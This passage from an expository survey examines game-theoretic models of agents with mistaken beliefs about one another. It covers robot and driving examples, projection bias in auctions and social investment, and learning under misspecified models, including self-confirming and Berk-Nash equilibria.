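In their simplest example, two agents want to keep a quantity x near zero. With no intervention it shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step. The agents can add to it or subtract from it, so that

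xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + u₁ₜ + u₂ₜ

At each step, each agent finds a Nash equilibrium of its own conjectured game over the next three steps and plays its first action from that equilibrium. Each knows its own cost function but is wrong about the other's. If both agents planned with agent 1's game, x would be multiplied by 0.712 at each step and shrink. If both used agent 2's game, the factor would be 0.730. When each uses its own, the factor is 1.278, so x grows until the agents reach the limits on their actions. With limits of ±50, x settles at about 309 or −309.

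This happens because each agent relies on the other to correct x. Moving x toward zero takes effort, and each agent uses its game to predict that the other will push so hard toward zero that the agent's own best move is to push slightly away. Both agents therefore push x away from zero, and at every step both forecast that x is about to fall.

Neither form of naive belief would cause this failure in the example. Under the same-type belief, the factor is 0.753, the same to three decimals as the agents would achieve with correct beliefs. Under the common-payoff belief, it is 0.740. An agent that believes the other is a copy of itself expects to share the work, so it does its half. The agents in the example are unstable because each believes that the other differs from itself in a particular way.

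Yıldırım and colleagues also simulate two firms whose supply decisions affect a market price, and vary the size of the firms' errors from 0 (correct beliefs) to 1. The price returns to normal as long as the error is below about 0.84. Above that level it moves away from normal, and at 0.9 it settles 88.6 above or below normal, so the damage is not proportional to the error. Their general test for stability guarantees a return to normal only up to 0.48, so a designer who relied on it would reject many pairs of controllers that work.

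### Errors too small to change the plan

When agents choose from a short list of actions, a small error about someone's costs often makes no difference, because the same action is still best. *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much error an equilibrium of a car's assumed game can tolerate. The equilibrium's robustness margin is half the smallest loss that any driver in the assumed game would incur by switching to another action while the others stayed put. If no entry in the assumed cost tables is wrong by more than this margin, the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the real game. The loss is halved because the assumed cost of the chosen action could be too low by the full error while that of the alternative is too high by the same amount.

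Beyond the margin, the joint action may no longer be an equilibrium, but any driver's gain from switching is still at most a multiple of the distance between the two games. Liu and colleagues add that margins are larger when the available actions are further apart. A car can therefore predict more reliably whether another car will yield than whether it will brake at 2 or 3 metres per second squared.

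But this guarantee covers one equilibrium at a time, and naive agents may be aiming for different ones. Suppose the corridor robots barely care who goes first, so that each gets 2.1 for going first and 2 for going second. They still get 0 each in a standoff and 1 each if both back up. Under the common-payoff belief, robot A is wrong about B's payoffs by at most 0.1. The equilibrium A is aiming for has a margin of 0.55, which is large enough to tolerate this error, so it is also an equilibrium of the true game. The same is true of the equilibrium B is aiming for. But because each robot aims for the equilibrium in which it goes first, both drive on and get 0, when either equilibrium would have given each of them at least 2.

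Reducing the difference from 0.1 to a millionth would not help. As long as each robot has any preference for going first, there is a single best plan for the team it imagines, in which both robots share its objective, and the two robots' plans clash. A small difference in objectives therefore does not guarantee a small loss. It did for the waiting robots, because a small change in a robot's target moved its plan only slightly.

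### The Traveler's Dilemma

A naive belief can also help agents escape a bad equilibrium. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level. If both choose the same level, they split the bonus. Game theorists call this the Traveler's Dilemma. Some of the payoffs are as follows, with agent 1 choosing the row.

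| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents would do well with 7 and 7. But if agent 1 expects a 7, it does better with 6, which earns it 10 instead of 9. If agent 2 foresees this, it does better with 5, and the same reasoning continues until they reach 0 and 0. This is the only equilibrium, and in it each agent gets 2 and the service is worthless.

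Conitzer and Oesterheld do not consider mistaken beliefs, but we can work out from their table what happens when both agents hold the common-payoff belief. Agent 1's largest possible payoff is 10, which it gets when it plays 6 and agent 2 plays 7. It thinks that agent 2 wants this outcome too, so it plays 6 and expects agent 2 to play 7. Agent 2 reasons the same way with the roles reversed, so it also plays 6. Each gets 8, which is less than the 10 it expected but four times what it would have got with correct beliefs. The service has a quality of 6 instead of 0.

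This depends on each agent aiming for its best imagined outcome. Agent 1's subjective game also has worse equilibria, including one in which agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1.

The same-type belief doesn't help. The belief is true because the game is symmetric, but the outcome is again 0 and 0. The two forms of naive belief therefore lead to payoffs of 8 and 2 in the same game.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that, with enough quality levels, the agents' objectives can be as closely aligned as one likes, which answers the possible objection that a bonus of 4 is too big for objectives that are "almost the same". Let quality run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with a bonus of 0.03. An agent that undercuts a tie loses 0.01 in quality and gains 0.015 in bonus, so the only equilibrium without randomising is still at zero, where each agent gets 0.015. Under the common-payoff belief, each agent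 plays 0.99 and gets 1.005, so in this example correct beliefs turn a tiny difference in objectives into a large loss.

### Inferring what agents believe about each other

An observer can mistake a clash between naive plans for a conflict of interests. Engineers who infer objectives from behaviour usually assume that the observed agents know each other's objectives. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *What Do Agents Think Others Would Do?*, call this approach level-1 inference and propose a level-2 version that drops the assumption.

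In this model, agent i has a true objective with parameters θⁱ and an estimate θⁱʲ of each other agent j's parameters. It finds an equilibrium of the game that these parameters define and carries out its own part. An observer sees only the resulting movements and looks for the values of θⁱ and θⁱʲ, for all the agents, that predict those movements with the smallest squared error. A naive belief is the special case θⁱʲ = θⁱ, so the observer could test for one by imposing that condition and checking how much worse the fit becomes.

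Khan and colleagues solve the problem by gradient descent. They start with a guess, compute each agent's equilibrium, calculate how the error changes with each parameter, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They prove that the problem is non-convex even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so the error may have several low points, and gradient descent can stop at one that isn't the lowest. The parameters enter through a matrix inverse, as in the network games, so the relationship between beliefs and actions is complicated even with simple costs.

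They also derive bounds on the error that remains when an observer uses the best level-1 explanation. In the upper bound, each agent contributes the square of a ratio, multiplied by the squared size of its planned solution. The ratio is the distance between the equations of the agent's imagined game and those of the true game, divided by the smallest singular value of the true game's matrix. A level-1 observer can therefore predict well when the agents' beliefs are nearly correct, unless that matrix is close to singular. The lower bound involves the distance between each agent's matrix and a kind of average over all the agents. In simulations of three-step games, level-1 inference did much worse as the agents' beliefs diverged, and level-2 inference performed better.

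Different beliefs don't always show in the agents' behavior, however. In a very short interaction, an observer can often reproduce everyone's moves exactly with a single game in which all the agents have correct beliefs. For example, two cars that stay in their lanes because each has misjudged the other look just like two cars whose objectives favor staying.

Khan and colleagues simulate such a case on a two-lane road 4 metres wide. Both cars' preferred position is the middle of the top lane, 1 metre from the edge. One starts there and the other in the bottom lane, almost level with it. They must stay at least 2 metres apart. Each car plans 1.5 seconds ahead and replans every 0.3 seconds, for 15 seconds. Over 64 runs, the experimenters vary each car's estimate of the other's preferred position between 0.5 and 4 metres.

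With correct estimates, the second car changed lanes successfully. With wrong estimates, it still changed lanes early in many runs, though sometimes with an abrupt swerve. In other runs the cars drove side by side for a while before the second one got across, and in others they stayed deadlocked. Both cars wanted the same position, so a car that assumed the other shared its target would have been right. The experiment shows that errors about objectives can cause a deadlock, but these errors are the opposite of naive ones, in which an agent assumes a shared objective that doesn't exist.

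The researchers then ran both kinds of inference on a run that began with a deadlock and ended with a lane change. The observer saw the cars' positions with a typical error of 10 centimetres. During the deadlock, both methods wrongly inferred that the cars' targets were near the middle of the road. Once the second car began to move across, both methods found the true targets, and level-2 inference also recovered the second car's mistaken belief about the first. Level-2 inference placed the first car's belief about the second on the correct side of the road but never reached the exact value. By then the cars were so far apart that the first car's belief no longer affected how it drove.

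## Projection of tastes and information in economic theory

The naive beliefs discussed so far are all or nothing, but people are seldom that extreme. Someone who loves opera may well overestimate how many others do, without thinking that everybody does. Psychologists call this the false-consensus effect, and economists call this and related errors projection. In their models, the size of the error ranges from 0 (correct beliefs) to 1 (full projection). Most applications are to auctions, where a bidder often has to guess what the object is worth to the others.

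### Taste projection

Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021), in *Projection of Private Values in Auctions*, study bidders who think that other people's valuations are closer to their own than they really are. If bidder i values the object at tᵢ and bidder j values it at tⱼ, then i perceives j's value as

αtᵢ + (1 − α)tⱼ

where α is the degree of projection. Bidder i can't observe tⱼ, so the error shows up in i's picture of the whole range of possible rivals. That picture has the right shape, but i squeezes it toward tᵢ.

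In their example, Bruce and Sheila bid for an apartment in central Melbourne, which is worth 500,000 Australian dollars to the average bidder. Bruce dislikes city life and values it at 300,000. Sheila grew up around the corner and values it at 700,000. Both should expect a stranger to value it at 500,000 on average. With α = 0.5, Bruce instead expects 400,000 and Sheila 600,000.

This is a mistake only because the model makes tastes independent and gives them a known distribution. If Bruce were unsure how popular city life is, his own dislike would be some evidence that it is unpopular, and a lower guess would be reasonable.

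Bidders in the model don't notice the error in themselves or in anyone else. Each bidder believes that everyone agrees with them about the distribution of values, that everyone knows this, and so on. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call the outcome a naive Bayesian equilibrium when each bidder plays their part of an equilibrium of the auction as they perceive it. It is a natural misinformed equilibrium in which each subjective game is a Bayesian game.

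### The bid in a first-price auction

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Bidding full value would leave no profit, so bidders bid less. How much less depends on how close they expect the next-highest bid to be.

Take two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A bidder with value t thinks the rival's value lies between αt and αt + 1 − α, with every point in that range equally likely. Call the lower end L. Suppose a rival with value v bids halfway between L and v. A bid of b then beats every rival whose value is below 2b − L, so the bidder thinks it wins with probability 2(b − L)/(1 − α). The expected profit is

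(t − b) × 2(b − L)/(1 − α)

which is highest at b = (t + L)/2. That is halfway between L and t, so the halfway rule is a best response to itself and therefore an equilibrium of the perceived auction. Putting in L = αt gives

b = (1 + α)t/2

A bidder with correct beliefs bids half their value, while one with α = 0.5 bids three quarters of it. If such a bidder has a value of 0.6, they think the rival's value is between 0.3 and 0.8, and bid 0.45 instead of 0.30.

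Bruce overbids too, even though he underestimates what the apartment is worth to Sheila. His bid matters only if it wins, so he bases it on how far below his own value the rivals he can beat are likely to be. Projection pulls his estimates of those lower values up toward his own, so he expects closer competition and bids more. When bidders instead correctly believe that tastes are correlated, those with high values bid more than they would if tastes were independent, and those with low values bid less.

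Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that, for any number of bidders, a bidder who projects their tastes bids (1 − α) times what they would bid under correct beliefs, plus α times their own value. The bidder with the highest value still wins, so the mistake only moves money to the seller. In the two-bidder example, the average price rises from 0.33 to 0.50 when α = 0.5. A bidder with correct beliefs can't exploit the others' error, because the others bid more aggressively and leave less profit. In the charging bay, by contrast, robot A gained from B's naive belief.

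Bidders also predict accurately how often they will win, which is one reason experience may not correct their error. The bidder with a value of 0.6 is right that the rival's value is lower with probability 0.6.

### Second-price auctions, reserve prices and common values

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. When values are private, it is optimal to bid one's value whatever the others do. Bidding more can only add wins at a price above that value, and bidding less can only lose profitable purchases. The optimal bid doesn't depend on beliefs about rivals, so projection has no effect on the bids, and the average price in the example stays at 0.33. Projecting bidders don't realise that this format is better for them, because they expect the same profit from both formats.

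Projection also changes the best reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept. A reserve makes the remaining bidders bid more, at the risk of no sale. With correct beliefs, the best reserve is above the seller's valuation and doesn't depend on the number of bidders. But bidders who project and have high values think few rivals value the object below the reserve, so the reserve raises their bids only a little, while the risk of no sale stays the same. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that the best reserve in a first-price auction falls as projection increases and as more bidders take part. In the two-bidder example, if the seller has no use for the object, the best reserve is 0.50 at α = 0 and about 0.46 at α = 0.2. When α exceeds 1/3, the seller does best with no reserve.

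Second-price auctions are no longer immune to taste projection when part of the object's value is uncertain and the same for everyone. Suppose the apartment needs repairs and each bidder has a private estimate of the cost. In an open auction, a third bidder drops out early. Sheila assumes that everybody likes the neighbourhood, so she concludes that the repairs must be expensive. Bruce assumes that the bidder didn't care for the city. Sheila, who is keener on the apartment, therefore becomes more pessimistic than Bruce about the repair costs.

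Suppose each bidder's valuation is a private taste plus the sum of two signals, one per bidder, with every taste and signal equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Sheila has a taste of 0.8 and a signal of 0.3, while Bruce's taste and signal are both 0.5. The apartment is then worth 1.6 to Sheila and 1.3 to Bruce.

| | Sheila's bid | Bruce's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, correct beliefs | 1.65 | 1.50 | Sheila |
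| Second-price, full projection | 1.40 | 1.50 | Bruce |
| First-price, full projection | 1.10 | 1.00 | Sheila |

In the second-price auction, a bidder should consider what a tie with the rival would imply. A bidder who fully projects assumes the rival has the same taste, and so infers from a tie that the rival also has the same signal. Each bidder therefore bids their taste plus twice their signal. This gives too much weight to the signals, so the apartment goes to the wrong person. In the first-price auction, Sheila also expects strong competition, which pushes her bid back up. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that when bidders project, the first-price auction is always more likely than the second-price auction to pick the bidder with the strongest private taste.

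Projection can help in bargaining. A buyer and a seller who don't know each other's values usually both hold out for a better price, so some worthwhile trades fail. According to *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade*, projection makes sellers with private values ask for less and buyers offer more, which saves some of these trades but not all.

### Information projection

People may also overestimate how much others know. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) represents the degree of this error by ρ. If someone else has a piece of your information with probability p, you think the probability is p + ρ(1 − p).

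His example is a dinner party. Alex cooks either fish or meat for Tanya. If Alex is kind, he tries to cook what she likes, but his information about her taste is right only two times in three. If he is selfish, he cooks what he likes, which suits her half the time. Tanya starts out thinking that kindness and selfishness are equally likely. After a dish she dislikes, she should still think there is a 40 per cent chance that he is kind. If she assumes that he knew her taste, she concludes that he is selfish. Under the same assumption, she overestimates the chance that he is kind after a dish she likes, but on average she underestimates it.

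Madarász extended the idea to games in *Projection Equilibrium* (2013). Players wrongly think that if they can make their action depend on some fact, others can too. Suppose Judith and Paul are playing cards. Judith gives probability 1 − ρ to the real Paul, who knows only his own cards and plays his actual strategy. She gives probability ρ to a fictional Paul who knows both hands and plays a best response to her strategy. In an information projection equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to such a mixture. In the full projection equilibrium, players also exaggerate the chance that others lack the information they lack themselves.

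Judith partly foresees that Paul projects onto her. The real Paul thinks she has seen his cards with probability ρ. But she isn't sure that she is facing the real Paul, and the fictional one knows exactly what she has seen. She therefore thinks that, on average, Paul puts this probability at only ρ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, that is 25 per cent, while the real Paul puts it at 50. Madarász also describes a "private" version without this foresight, in which each player starts from an ordinary equilibrium, comes to suspect that their own information has leaked, and assumes that the other is unaware of the suspicion.

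### When everyone is willing and nobody invests

Madarász's main application is to investments that benefit the investor only if the other person is willing too, such as starting a partnership, speaking up against an unpopular rule, or approaching someone in a bar. Judith and Paul each have a private value for getting together, equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each decides whether to make a move. If both values are positive and at least one of them moves, each gets their value. Anyone who makes a move toward someone who isn't interested loses c. If neither moves, both get 0.

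An interested Judith gains from moving only if Paul is interested but silent. Suppose interested people move when their value is above some threshold x. The chance that Paul is interested but silent is then x/2, and the chance that he isn't interested is 1/2. At the threshold, the expected gain x × x/2 must equal the expected cost c/2, so x = √c.

If Judith projects, she thinks that with probability ρ Paul knows she is interested and would make the move himself if he liked her. The chance that her own move makes a difference falls to (1 − ρ)x/2, so the threshold rises to √(c/(1 − ρ)). With c = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.71. In the private version, it is √c/(1 − ρ), which equals 1 for the same values, so practically nobody moves.

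They then misread each other's silence. At the threshold of 0.71, if Paul stays silent, the probability that he is interested is 41 per cent. An interested Judith puts it at 26 per cent, because she thinks he may well have known how she felt. If she weren't interested, she would put it at 46 per cent, because she would think he might be holding back out of tact. Either way, her estimate errs toward his wanting the opposite of what she wants.

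The effect builds if the situation repeats while the cost falls. Let ρ = 0.5, and let the cost start at 0.5 and halve each round. In the first round the threshold is 1, so everyone stays silent. Judith should learn nothing from this, since Paul would have been silent either way. But she thinks that an interested Paul had an even chance of knowing her feelings and acting on them, so she halves her odds that he is interested. In the next round her lower odds exactly offset the lower cost, and the threshold is 1 again. After ten rounds the cost is about 0.001, nobody has spoken, and Judith thinks the chance that Paul is interested is about one in a thousand. With correct beliefs, 99.9 per cent of mutually interested pairs would have got together by then.

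Madarász proves that such a sequence of costs exists for any positive ρ. The proof assumes that people don't plan ahead, and that in every round they suspect a new leak of their feelings. The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If Judith suspected only one leak, at the start, later silences would add little to what she wrongly inferred from the first.

Psychologists call the resulting pattern pluralistic ignorance. Employees who all dislike a practice mistake one another's silence for support. This is the reverse of a naive belief, because people who want the same thing come to believe they don't, so telling them to assume less agreement would worsen their mistake.

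### Type projection

In *Knowing me, imagining you*, Breitmoser (2015) proposes a third model. A player's type is whatever is private to that player, such as a valuation, a signal or a concern for fairness. Each player gives weight 1 − ρ to the true distribution of the others' types and weight ρ to the possibility that they all share the player's own type. In a type projection equilibrium, each type plays a best response given these beliefs and the strategies the other types actually use.

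A taste projector imagines rivals bunched around his or her own value, while a type projector imagines some chance of meeting an exact copy. This difference changes how people bid. Suppose everyone with a value of 0.6 bids 0.40 in a first-price auction. A type projector with that value thinks that bidding 0.401 would beat the copy for certain, for only 0.001 more. Everyone wants to edge ahead in this way until no profit is left, and then a lower bid becomes better because it can still beat weaker rivals at a profit. No fixed bid is stable, so bidders randomise. In a later version, Breitmoser (2017) proves this for a family of two-bidder auctions with ρ strictly between 0 and 1. In these auctions, bidders never bid less than they would with correct beliefs, and they favour the upper end of their range.

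The two models are harder to distinguish when values take a few discrete levels. *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement* (2026) represents taste projection by adding weight to the bidder's own level, much as Breitmoser does.

Breitmoser and Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues disagree more seriously about foresight. In Breitmoser's model, bidders know how others really bid, including how projection affects those bids. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues object that anyone clever enough to work this out would probably notice the same bias in themselves and correct it. That objection to full foresight seems right, but they concede that complete naivety is probably too simple as well, since laboratory experiments on information projection suggest that people fall somewhere in between.

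### Full projection and the naive equilibrium

| | Taste projection | Information projection | Type projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player projects | Own valuation | Own information | Own type, including any private signal |
| Mistaken belief about a rival | "Your value is close to mine" | "You may know what I know" | "You may be exactly like me" |
| Foresight of others' errors | None | Partial, or none in the private version | Full |
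| Full projection gives a naive equilibrium | Yes, with private values | No | Yes |

At α = 1, a bidder holds the same-type belief that every rival has the bidder's own value. In a first-price auction with private values, the bidder then bids that full value, expecting a rival to top anything less. Full type projection leads to the same bid. Foresight no longer matters under full projection, because the bidder gives no weight to rivals of other types.

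Under full information projection, by contrast, Judith becomes certain that Paul knows what she wants, but she doesn't think that he wants it too. Information projection has no effect if two players have the same information, however much their objectives differ.

None of the three models covers the common-payoff belief. A bidder with that belief would think her rivals wanted her to win at the lowest possible price, so she would bid almost nothing. Since the same-type belief raises bids and the common-payoff belief lowers them, overbidding can be evidence only for the same-type belief.

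### Other explanations of overbidding

Projection could explain why people often overbid in first-price auctions, but so could risk aversion. A risk-averse bidder bids more, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. If a profit of p has utility proportional to pᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, and n bidders have values drawn uniformly from a range starting at zero, then each bids a fraction (n − 1)/(n − 1 + a) of their value, according to a formula that Breitmoser reports. With two bidders and a = 1/3, the fraction is 0.75. A taste projector with α = 0.5 bids the same fraction, so we could not distinguish them from bids in that auction alone. With five bidders, the fraction is 0.92 for the risk-averse bidder and 0.90 for the projector, which would still be hard to separate.

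Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest asking bidders which auction format they prefer. Risk-averse bidders, at least those who become less cautious as they get richer, prefer the second-price auction, whereas projecting bidders are indifferent. Breitmoser replies that risk aversion doesn't change the equilibrium bids in standard common-value auctions, where type projectors overbid even more than with private values.

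Overbidding for common-value objects has its own standard explanation, cursed equilibrium. As *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) explains, a cursed player knows how often others take each action and how likely each state of the world is, but ignores the connection between the two. Such a bidder doesn't realise that winning suggests the other bidders had worse news about the object. With purely private values there is no such news, so cursed bidders bid as the standard theory predicts. Cursedness makes no difference to the investment game either. One could still combine risk aversion for private values with cursedness for common values. Breitmoser prefers type projection because a single bias covers both cases, but this argument from simplicity needs support from data.

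A third rival explanation is level-k reasoning, in which people reason only a few steps from a crude guess, such as that others bid at random. Depending on how values are distributed, this can lead to underbidding as well as overbidding, whereas taste projection never leads to underbidding in a first-price auction. Level-k also did worse than ordinary equilibrium at predicting bids in the laboratory test reported in *Going... going... wrong* (2021).

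Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues don't claim that projection explains all overbidding. Experimenters usually tell each bidder what the object will be worth in cash, and people have a fair idea of how much others value cash, so bidders may not project their tastes much. Projection also can't explain why bidders in experiments depart from bidding their true values in second-price auctions with private values. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues expect projection to matter more for real goods, such as art, wine or apartments, which bidders value according to their own tastes.

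## When learning corrects the mistaken belief and when it does not

The two robots waiting along a street each expected a cost of 0 and got 4. Whether they recover depends on what they can observe afterwards and which of their assumptions they can doubt.

### Robots that can see each other

Suppose each robot sees where the other waited, and next time goes to the best position on the assumption that the other will wait there again. Setting the derivative of robot 1's cost to zero gives

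u₁ = (t₁ + ku₂)/(1 + k)

and robot 2 follows the same rule with the labels swapped. If the robots are a distance d apart in one round, their distance in the next is

(T − kd)/(1 + k)

where a negative number means that they have changed sides. The only distance that repeats itself is T/(1 + 2k), the distance at the Nash equilibrium. Each round multiplies the remaining error by −k/(1 + k), so the error shrinks while the robots end up alternately too close and too far apart. With k = 1 and T = 2, the distance goes from 2 to 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 on its way to 0.67, and one round is enough to cut each robot's cost from 4 to 1. With k = 10, the robots nearly swap places in the first round, and the error takes 49 rounds to fall below 1 per cent of its initial size.

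The robots reach this outcome without forming a correct belief about each other's customers. Each only has to give up its forecast of where the other will be. A robot that also used the other's behavior to infer its objective could locate the other's customer in two rounds. Suppose robot 2 goes to 0 after seeing robot 1 at −1. If robot 1 knows k and assumes that robot 2 is best-responding, it can infer that robot 2's customer is at 1.

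### Robots that see only their own cost

Now suppose the robots can't see each other, and each learns only its own total cost after every round. Each robot's software allows for a constant loss of unknown size, such as interference on the radio link. Robot 1 waits at t₁, believes that robot 2 is there too, and records a cost of kT², which is 4 in the example. It concludes that the constant loss is 4. A constant loss doesn't change the best place to wait, so robot 1 returns to t₁, records another 4, and has no reason to revise its belief. Robot 2 does the same at t₂, and both robots repeat these choices indefinitely.

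A small experiment would expose the error. Suppose robot 1 moves a distance δ, which happens to take it toward robot 2. According to its own model, it has moved away from both its customer and its partner, so its cost should rise by (1 + k)δ². Its cost actually changes by (1 + k)δ² − 2kTδ. With δ = 0.1, robot 1 expects a cost of 4.02 and gets 3.62. If it had moved the other way, its cost would have been 4.42. Even if every reading included random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a hundred trials would be ample to detect the difference, and robot 1 could use the size of the difference to calculate how far away its partner is.

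But robot 1 is certain that it already has the best position, so it expects any experiment only to raise its cost. If it did experiment, it would move to 0, which would cut its own cost from 4 to 2 and robot 2's from 4 to 1. Robot 2 would get most of the benefit and would conclude that the interference had eased.

### Self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and nothing it observes during play contradicts them. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else. When the robots can't see each other, their naive equilibrium is self-confirming but isn't a Nash equilibrium. Once each robot sees the other's position, it must predict that position correctly, so the Nash equilibrium is the only self-confirming equilibrium.

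Unlike self-confirming equilibrium, Berk-Nash equilibrium does not require beliefs to fit the observations perfectly. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, credit Berk-Nash equilibrium to Esponda and Pouzo. Each player has a fixed set of hypotheses, all of which may be false. The player settles on whichever hypothesis fits its data best and plays a best response to it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures fit by how far the predicted distribution of observations is from the actual one. If the noise is normal and a hypothesis gets only the average wrong, the divergence is proportional to the square of that error. Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false comes to believe the ones with the smallest divergence.

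Suppose the robots' software can't estimate the loss from interference at more than 3. Robot 1 settles on an estimate of 3, the closest it can get, but keeps observing a loss of 4. The naive equilibrium is still a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer self-confirming because Robot 1's observations contradict its belief.

| What each robot observes | What it can doubt | Where the robots settle | Kind of equilibrium |
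|---|---|---|---|
| The other's position | Where the other will be | −1/3 and 1/3 | Nash |
| Its own cost | The size of a constant loss | −1 and 1 | Self-confirming |
| Its own cost | The size of a constant loss, up to 3 | −1 and 1 | Berk-Nash only |

An engineer who checked the robots' logs would find the error in the last case, because the forecasts are always too low by 1, but not in the second case, where the forecasts are perfect.

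### Players who don't know that they disagree

When players blame the environment for surprises that really come from each other, even a tiny initial error can prevent them from learning the truth. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023), in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*, study two producers who pollute a shared environment. Producer i chooses an output xᵢ. Neither sees the other's output, but both observe the quality of the environment,

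y = a − θ(x₁ + x₂) + noise

where a is the baseline quality and θ is the damage per unit of output. Each producer's payoff is y + xᵢ − ½xᵢ², so its best output is 1 minus its estimate of θ. The true θ is 0.8, and at first the producers know only that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Producer 1 knows a. Producer 2 is slightly too optimistic about a and never doubts its own figure.

If both producers know that they disagree about a, the error does little harm. Producer 2 finds the environment worse than it expected, attributes the shortfall to θ, and so overestimates θ. If it overestimates a by 0.01, its estimate of θ settles at about 0.827, and a smaller initial error leads to a smaller final one. In a companion paper, Murooka and Yamamoto prove that beliefs converge to this point with probability 1. Producer 2 loses a little by cutting its output, but producer 1 gains more from the cleaner environment.

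Now suppose that each producer assumes the other shares its view of a. They are projecting a view of the world rather than a taste, but they reason as naive agents do. Murooka and Yamamoto prove that the probability of their beliefs settling close to the truth is then zero, however slight producer 2's optimism. If the optimism is small enough, one producer becomes certain that θ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9.

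To see why, suppose their estimates of θ have drifted to 0.79 and 0.81, and ignore the small disagreement about a. Producer 1 makes 0.21 units and assumes that producer 2 does too, so it expects damage of 0.79 × 0.42, or 0.332. But producer 2 makes only 0.19, so the actual damage is 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.320. Because the damage is lower than it expected, producer 1 would infer from this observation alone that θ is 0.762. Producer 2 expects a total output of 0.38, finds more damage than it predicted, and would infer that θ is 0.842. Their estimates were 0.02 apart, but the values they would infer from this observation are 0.08 apart. Each observation changes their estimates only slightly, because those already rest on a lot of data, but on average it pushes them further apart.

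If the producers had agreed about *a* from the start, they would have interpreted every observation the same way, no gap would have opened, and they would have learned the truth.

In *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* (2025), Murooka and Yamamoto extend the result to partial projection, however small. Learning can fail even if one player is fully rational and knows about the other's mistake. But the proof requires that a change in beliefs about θ affect the outcome, through the players' actions, in the opposite direction to θ's direct effect and more strongly. Some team projects and contests meet this condition. Two firms competing on quantity meet it only if each firm's marginal cost falls as it produces more, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual textbook case of constant marginal cost.

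The finding that beliefs become extreme is also less secure than the finding that learning fails. At 0.7 and 0.9, producer 1 expects damage of 0.42 and producer 2 expects 0.18, but both observe 0.32 on average. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one, and Murooka and Yamamoto concede that players who are surprised this regularly might revise their models. Compared with correct beliefs, producer 1 gains 0.075 and producer 2 loses 0.085, so their combined payoff falls by only 0.01.

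These producers might notice their mistake if they could see each other's output. But seeing everything doesn't help with an assumption that an agent never questions. *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence* (Ba and Gindin, 2021) describes two engineers who overestimate their own ability. They see each other's efforts and results, and each knows how able the other claims to be. When results disappoint them, each blames the quality of the project. If each then works harder to make up for a supposedly poor project, the results fall even further short of what they expect from that effort, and both become more pessimistic about the project. Ba and Gindin show that, under certain conditions, the engineers' beliefs converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Both engineers may end up better off, since each benefits from the other's extra work.

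### Correcting the payoff table

Varsos and colleagues propose a different kind of learning for misinformation games, in which each player has its own, possibly wrong, payoff table. In their adaptation procedure, each player plays its part of an equilibrium of its own table, and everyone then learns the true payoffs of the resulting joint action. Each player corrects that one entry in its table, and they play again. The procedure branches when a player has several equilibrium strategies or randomises, and it stops when no branch produces a new set of tables.

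In a finite game, learning always stops after at most as many steps as there are joint actions. In an infinite game, it can go on forever. Suppose a player can choose any positive whole number x and receives 1/x, but believes she will receive 1/x + 1. She chooses 1, expecting 2, and gets 1. She corrects her belief about 1, so 2 now looks best. She expects 1.5 from it but gets 0.5. She then tries 3, 4 and so on, receiving less each time.

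Learning can stop before the tables are correct. In Varsos and colleagues' main example, with two players and two actions each, the only stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the actual game, yet at least half the entries in each player's table are still wrong. The players do well there because the remaining errors don't affect their choices.

Naive players may never discover their mistake. Under the common-payoff belief, Ana goes to the opera, Ben goes to the football, and they learn that each of them got 0. Both already believed that missing each other would give each of them 0. They are wrong only about what the other gets when they meet, and they never meet, so the result gives them no reason to change their beliefs and they miss each other again. The corridor robots repeat their standoff for the same reason.

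In the charging bay, robot B corrects one entry in its payoff table but keeps losing. B believes A is the same type, so it leaves early, expecting A to leave too. It then learns that A gets 3 by staying, not the 2 it had assumed. But B also believes that A would get 3 if both left, so A is indifferent according to B's corrected table. Leaving early together is therefore still an equilibrium in that table, and B can keep leaving early. A would actually get 2 if both left, but B never finds this out because A never leaves.

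The procedure changes what players believe about payoffs, but they never ask why the other did something unexpected. Ana could work out Ben's preference from his choice to go to the football. For naive agents, the other's choice is often more informative than the payoffs.

### Learning from other people's choices

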